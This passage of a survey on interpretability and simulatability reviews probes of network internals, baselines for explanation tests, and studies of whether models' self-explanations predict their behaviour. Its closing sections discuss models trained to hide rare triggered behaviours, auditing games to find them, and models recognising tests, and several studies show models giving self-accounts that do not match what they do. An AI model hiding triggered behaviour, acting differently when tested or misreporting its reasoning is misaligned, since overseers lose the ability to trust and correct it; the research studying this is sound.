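Shai and colleagues trained transformers on such sources and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the activations. When a source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one such source the possible points form a fractal. The same fractal appeared in the transformer's activations and became clearer during training. For the three-bit source, the network also represented belief states differently even when they gave the same next-token forecast. The last layer merged some of these states, but the researchers recovered the full arrangement by combining activations from all the layers. Similarly, the full board can be read from the Othello network's middle layers,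 even when a simpler summary would give the next move.

These results suggest that next-token training can lead a network to track more of the source's state than it needs to predict the next token. The sources were small, the researchers already knew their rules, and they read the networks' activations without editing them. The evidence for planning in a large language model includes such edits. Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it represents a possible last word for the second line before starting that line. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that suppressing that word or inserting another changed the line that followed.

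### Several explanations for the same network

In the Clock and Pizza experiments, two networks used different procedures, and tests could tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small so that they could check every possible explanation of certain kinds. One function outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each version has its own intermediate steps, which researchers can look for in the activations.

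Many explanations passed the same tests. Different parts of one network each reproduced its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the intervention tests, and one algorithm could pass them in more than one part of the network. A researcher who stopped at the first success would have had no reason to suspect there were others.

Multiple explanations are more likely with such a small task, because two binary inputs have only four combinations and many intermediate steps fit all four. The formula for modular addition has to fit about 1.4 million scores, which leaves fewer alternatives, but McCracken and colleagues' more abstract description shows that it still leaves more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or control the network. Uniqueness matters much more for the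 claim that a network uses the same procedure as its source, because a second explanation that passes the same tests undermines that claim.

### Dead salmon

Tests of a model's internals can also find structure in networks that have learned nothing. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots of apparent brain activity, but these disappeared when the researchers corrected for the thousands of comparisons they had made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also by Méloux and colleagues, warns that probes and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives, including a random network.

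In Li and colleagues' Othello study, a nonlinear probe read about 74% of squares correctly from an untrained network, which chose an illegal move 93% of the time. An untrained network still passes on information about which squares players have used, and a probe can learn the rest from common patterns. Only the probe's much higher accuracy on the trained network, together with the edits to that network's activations, supports the claim that the network learned to track the board.

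An untrained network isn't always a demanding enough baseline for a probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated how much of the Othello board someone could predict by noting who placed each disc and ignoring every later change of colour. A probe that does no better gives no evidence that the network has learned the central rule of the game. In the released random-game network, the linear "mine or yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The force and ellipse probes on planetary orbits need the same kind of comparison.

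## Forecasting a model's own outputs

When the source is a model, the predictor may be a person, a second model, or the same model answering questions about its own behaviour. The predictor often receives an explanation, such as a list of the words that influenced a decision or the model's own account of its reasoning. Tests of simulatability measure whether the predictor forecasts better with the explanation than without it, as it should if the explanation conveys the model's rule.

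### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In *forward simulation*, the predictor receives an input and forecasts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the predictor receives an input and the model's output, then forecasts the output for an altered version of that input. Suppose the lender's model, which uses only income, has refused a low earner from a poor district. In a counterfactual test, an auditor might have to forecast the model's decision if the same applicant moved to a rich district. An auditor who relies on postcodes would forecast approval, but the model would refuse the applicant again.

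Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed both kinds of test in 2017. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to isolate what explanations contribute. Their participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One of the networks they studied judged whether film reviews were positive, and another judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four phases:

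1. The participant studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the network's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The participant put the examples away and forecast the network's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The participant forecast the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The improvement from phase 2 to phase 4 measures the effect of the explanations, though some of it could come from seeing the examples twice. Participants never saw explanations for the test inputs, because many explanations reveal the output. They also had to answer every question, so a method couldn't score well by covering only a few easy inputs.

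Only two of the five methods clearly helped. LIME, which approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum, raised accuracy on the personal records by 11 points, from an average of 71%. A method that shows the most similar stored example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. These were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

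### High scores without the rule

If a model refuses 95% of the requests in a test, a predictor that always predicts refusal scores 95% without identifying any of the requests the model accepts.

A predictor can also score well by ignoring the model and answering the questions itself. Suppose the model and the simulator each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

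$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

If they tend to make the same mistakes, they agree even more often. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by choosing test inputs so that the model was right on half of them. The simulator in the example would then score only 50%.

In counterfactual tests, a third baseline predicts that the model will give the same answer it gave to the original input, much as a persistence forecast predicts that today's weather will match yesterday's. This baseline does well when most changes to the input leave the answer unchanged.

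A corrected score compares the predictor's accuracy A with the accuracy B of a baseline:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

This is the skill score used in meteorology, with error rates in place of squared errors. If always predicting refusal is 95% accurate, a predictor with 96% accuracy has a corrected score of 0.2, and one with 90% accuracy has a corrected score of −1.

Explanations create a further problem when they give away the output they are supposed to explain. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) therefore sorts explanations into two groups, according to whether a simulator can work out the output from the explanation alone. It computes the average gain in accuracy for each group and then averages the two gains. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations give the output away and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 don't help. The ordinary average gain is 27 points,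 and the adjusted one is 15.

### What a model's account of itself adds

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced counterfactual tests for explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader of this explanation would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

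Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality, using only follow-up questions to which the explanation implies an answer. *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied cases.

Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two fairly accurate people answering the questions independently would agree about as often (82%), and the study did not measure how well people could forecast without the explanations. The content of the explanations did matter, since precision fell from 83% to 38% in a control experiment where a model had to justify the answer it had rejected. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that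 people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) added the missing baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including medical records, personnel files and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually came from real records and differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five other language models forecast each model's answer to the second case, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. Mayne and colleagues then calculated the corrected score above, using the forecast made without the explanation as the baseline.

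Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. That share varied widely by subject, from 43% on diabetes records to 6% on moral dilemmas. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, explanations achieved 36% of the possible improvement, and even a perfect forecaster could have reached only 78%.

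In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five forecasters were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A forecaster might benefit from any sensible discussion of a case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In all five model families, the models' own explanations raised the corrected score by more than the substitutes did, with differences of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit was not specific to the model being forecast.

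The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference could also arise because a model's factual beliefs and habits influence both its answers and anything it writes about a case. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of privileged knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models to forecast how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. When both models were given the same training data about one model's behaviour, the other model forecast that behaviour as well as the model itself did.

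Self-explanations also help people forecast a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed participants a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and asked how it would answer a related one. The participants forecast more accurately when they could also read the robot's explanation. Two language models acting as judges also improved, the weaker by about 0.31 on average and the stronger by about 0.15. The stronger judge improved less because it already forecast fairly well without the explanations.

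The judges may have improved with explanations partly because they answered more often. They could decline to make a forecast, and declining probably counted against them. This could explain why the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 0.405 on one type of question, which is worse than flipping a coin. Hase and Bansal avoided this ambiguity by requiring participants to always answer.

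None of these tests shows that an explanation describes the model's actual procedure. For instance, Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 would help someone predict its sums, even though it adds in a different way.

### Which explanations help most

A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared several kinds of explanation on the same task. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini forecast their answers to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of forecasts that matched the model's answer exactly.

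| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

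A single token usually gives too little context to be useful. Rewording the evidence more fluently removed most of its value. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but in the yes-or-no study it did no better than justifications written afterwards, so its advantage may depend on the task.

Much of the gain also came from information about the passage. When the judge read Llama's reasoning but forecast the other two models, it still gained 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of its gain when forecasting Llama. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning given to the judge includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office, so the judge could infer that the model would give no answer.

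Forecasting is harder when the output is a whole text, because many wordings would be acceptable. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore breaks each explanation into separate points and measures precision, the share of expected points that appear in the model's next output. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that its news summaries include the key event, the test was whether its summary of another article did so. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. When the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation as an instruction, precision rose to 1.00. The model could therefore do what its explanations described, but often didn't when giving medical suggestions.

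### Simulators that bypass the explanation

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use other predictors instead. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares simple algorithms with Hase and Bansal's participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models to compare explanations based on *concepts*, which are patterns in a network's activations that researchers describe with typical words. They gave each language model a description of the task and examples of the network's outputs with explanations, and it then predicted the network's outputs on new inputs without explanations. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7.

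A follow-up paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found that simulators often performed well without the explanations. In one condition, the simulator received only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the network's outputs, and still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

The test inputs were split evenly between ones the network got right and ones it got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. To score 0.7, it had to match at least 40% of the network's errors. The same inputs probably misled both models, and some of the "errors" may have been correct answers to mislabeled inputs. Balancing the inputs this way therefore doesn't remove the benefit a simulator gets from sharing the network's errors.

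Explanations improved these scores only slightly. For a network that sorted biographies by occupation, one method described "dentist" with the words "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against that occupation, while another used "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for it. The simulator scored 0.712 with either method. On film reviews, it gave the correct label almost every time regardless of the prompt, so it wasn't reproducing the network's errors. Telling the simulator to imitate the network generally made its forecasts worse.

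The researchers suggest that simulators mostly solve the task themselves, but they don't rule out that simulators sometimes use explanations. Explanations helped more on hard tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations. The follow-up introduced an empty explanation that gave only the name of the predicted class. With anonymous labels, this revealed, for example, that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and it outscored every real method. Explanations could therefore score well by revealing the hidden names, which contain no information about how the network chooses between classes. The researchers recommend always including an empty explanation as a baseline and testing more heavily on inputs that the network gets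 wrong.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI applied the same idea to individual neurons. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2, and GPT-4 generated a short description of what the neuron responds to. Given only this description and some text, GPT-4 then predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The description's score was essentially the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's actual activations.

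Suppose a neuron responds to the word "sun" only in passages about astronomy, but a researcher describes it simply as responding to "sun". A text of 1,000 tokens contains the word ten times, five of them in astronomy passages. Forecasts based on the description are right for 995 tokens, but so are forecasts that the neuron never responds. Correlation with the neuron's actual responses distinguishes the two, because the description scores about 0.71 and a constant forecast gets no credit. However, if the researcher tests the description only on passages that activate the neuron, every "sun" is in an astronomy passage and the description scores 1.

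Descriptions like this state when a part of the network is active, but not how it affects the output. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such information helps someone forecast a model's behaviour. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function's results in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

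A forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original exchange and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also query one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a *natural-language autoencoder*, which writes descriptions of them
- a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks them into features, each with a short description

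None of the tools improved the forecasts for either target model, and using forecasters from two other companies didn't change this. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Activation readings may not contain the connection, or these tools may fail to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the forecaster change the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to forecast.

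### Forecasts or mechanisms

These results bear on a dispute about what it takes to understand a model. The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI* argues that the right standard is accurate forecasts under unfamiliar conditions. Doctors prescribe lithium and administer anaesthesia without fully knowing how they work, and employers trust people with dangerous jobs without scanning their brains, so the paper argues that demanding more of AI would be a double standard. It proposes a benchmark on which every method makes probability forecasts under four increasingly difficult sets of conditions, the hardest being transfer to another model.

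The best argument for this view is that a wrong forecast of what the model will do next week can show that the explanation behind it is wrong. Other checks can miss a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed that several incompatible accounts of a network's internals can pass the same tests, and people's ratings don't reliably identify the useful explanations.

The paper also reports a pilot on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using two sets of factual questions. The pilot used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Under unfamiliar conditions, forecasts from a linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.501, which the paper describes as chance, and forecasts from the model's behaviour scored 0.104. (Always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 if the squared errors for both outcomes are added, and 0.25 if only one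 is counted.) A single probe on one small model is weak evidence against mechanistic methods in general.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the search for mechanisms. They distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's. They compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can trust only because of outside evidence such as the oracle's track record.

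This matters most for rare conditional behaviour. Suppose a model follows its instructions except when a particular phrase appears, and no test contains the phrase. Someone who forecasts that the model always follows its instructions will be right on every test. Correcting for a baseline doesn't help, because the baseline is also perfect, so the formula divides by zero. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score measures average cases and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also occasionally saw signs that models recognised the test, which weakens the analogy with lithium, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

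Someone who understood the mechanism might find the part of the network that checks for the phrase, and there is some evidence that looking inside can help. In *auditing games*, researchers train a model to hide a behaviour and ask an investigator to find it. Tools of the kind that Karvonen and colleagues tested have clearly helped. The researchers attribute much of this success to the narrow training that planted the behaviour, because it leaves unusual concepts active where nothing in the prompt explains them. They found no such traces for naturally occurring behaviour. A tool that reads only activations might also miss a trigger that isn't in the prompt, and the investigator would then have to study the network's parameters.

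Investigators can also use these tools to suggest hypotheses to test later. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published successes of this kind, including a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. In each case, they found that a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This favours forecasting, though a cause is easier to guess once someone has noticed the behaviour, and behaviour with a rare trigger may go unnoticed.

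A competition could test whether access to a model's parameters improves forecasts of its behaviour. The organisers would train some models to behave differently under a rare condition, mixing the relevant examples into ordinary training to avoid obvious traces, and leave other models without a hidden behaviour. Two teams with equal budgets would study the models, one using only prompts and answers and the other also using the parameters. Each team would then commit to probabilities for how every model behaves under a list of conditions the team hasn't been allowed to test, including some that trigger the hidden behaviours. The organisers would score these triggered conditions separately so that good forecasts on the many ordinary ones didn't hide failures. They would also use the models without a hidden behaviour to check whether a team was predicting one in every model.

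If the team with the parameters forecast the triggered behaviour better without raising more false alarms, that would be strong evidence that studying mechanisms helps. If the other team did equally well, access to the parameters would not have improved the forecasts. The competition would also need to include naturally occurring behaviours, since success with planted ones might not carry over to them.

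Neither result would establish explanatory faithfulness, but either would show whether someone worried about rare failures gains anything from trying to identify the procedure.
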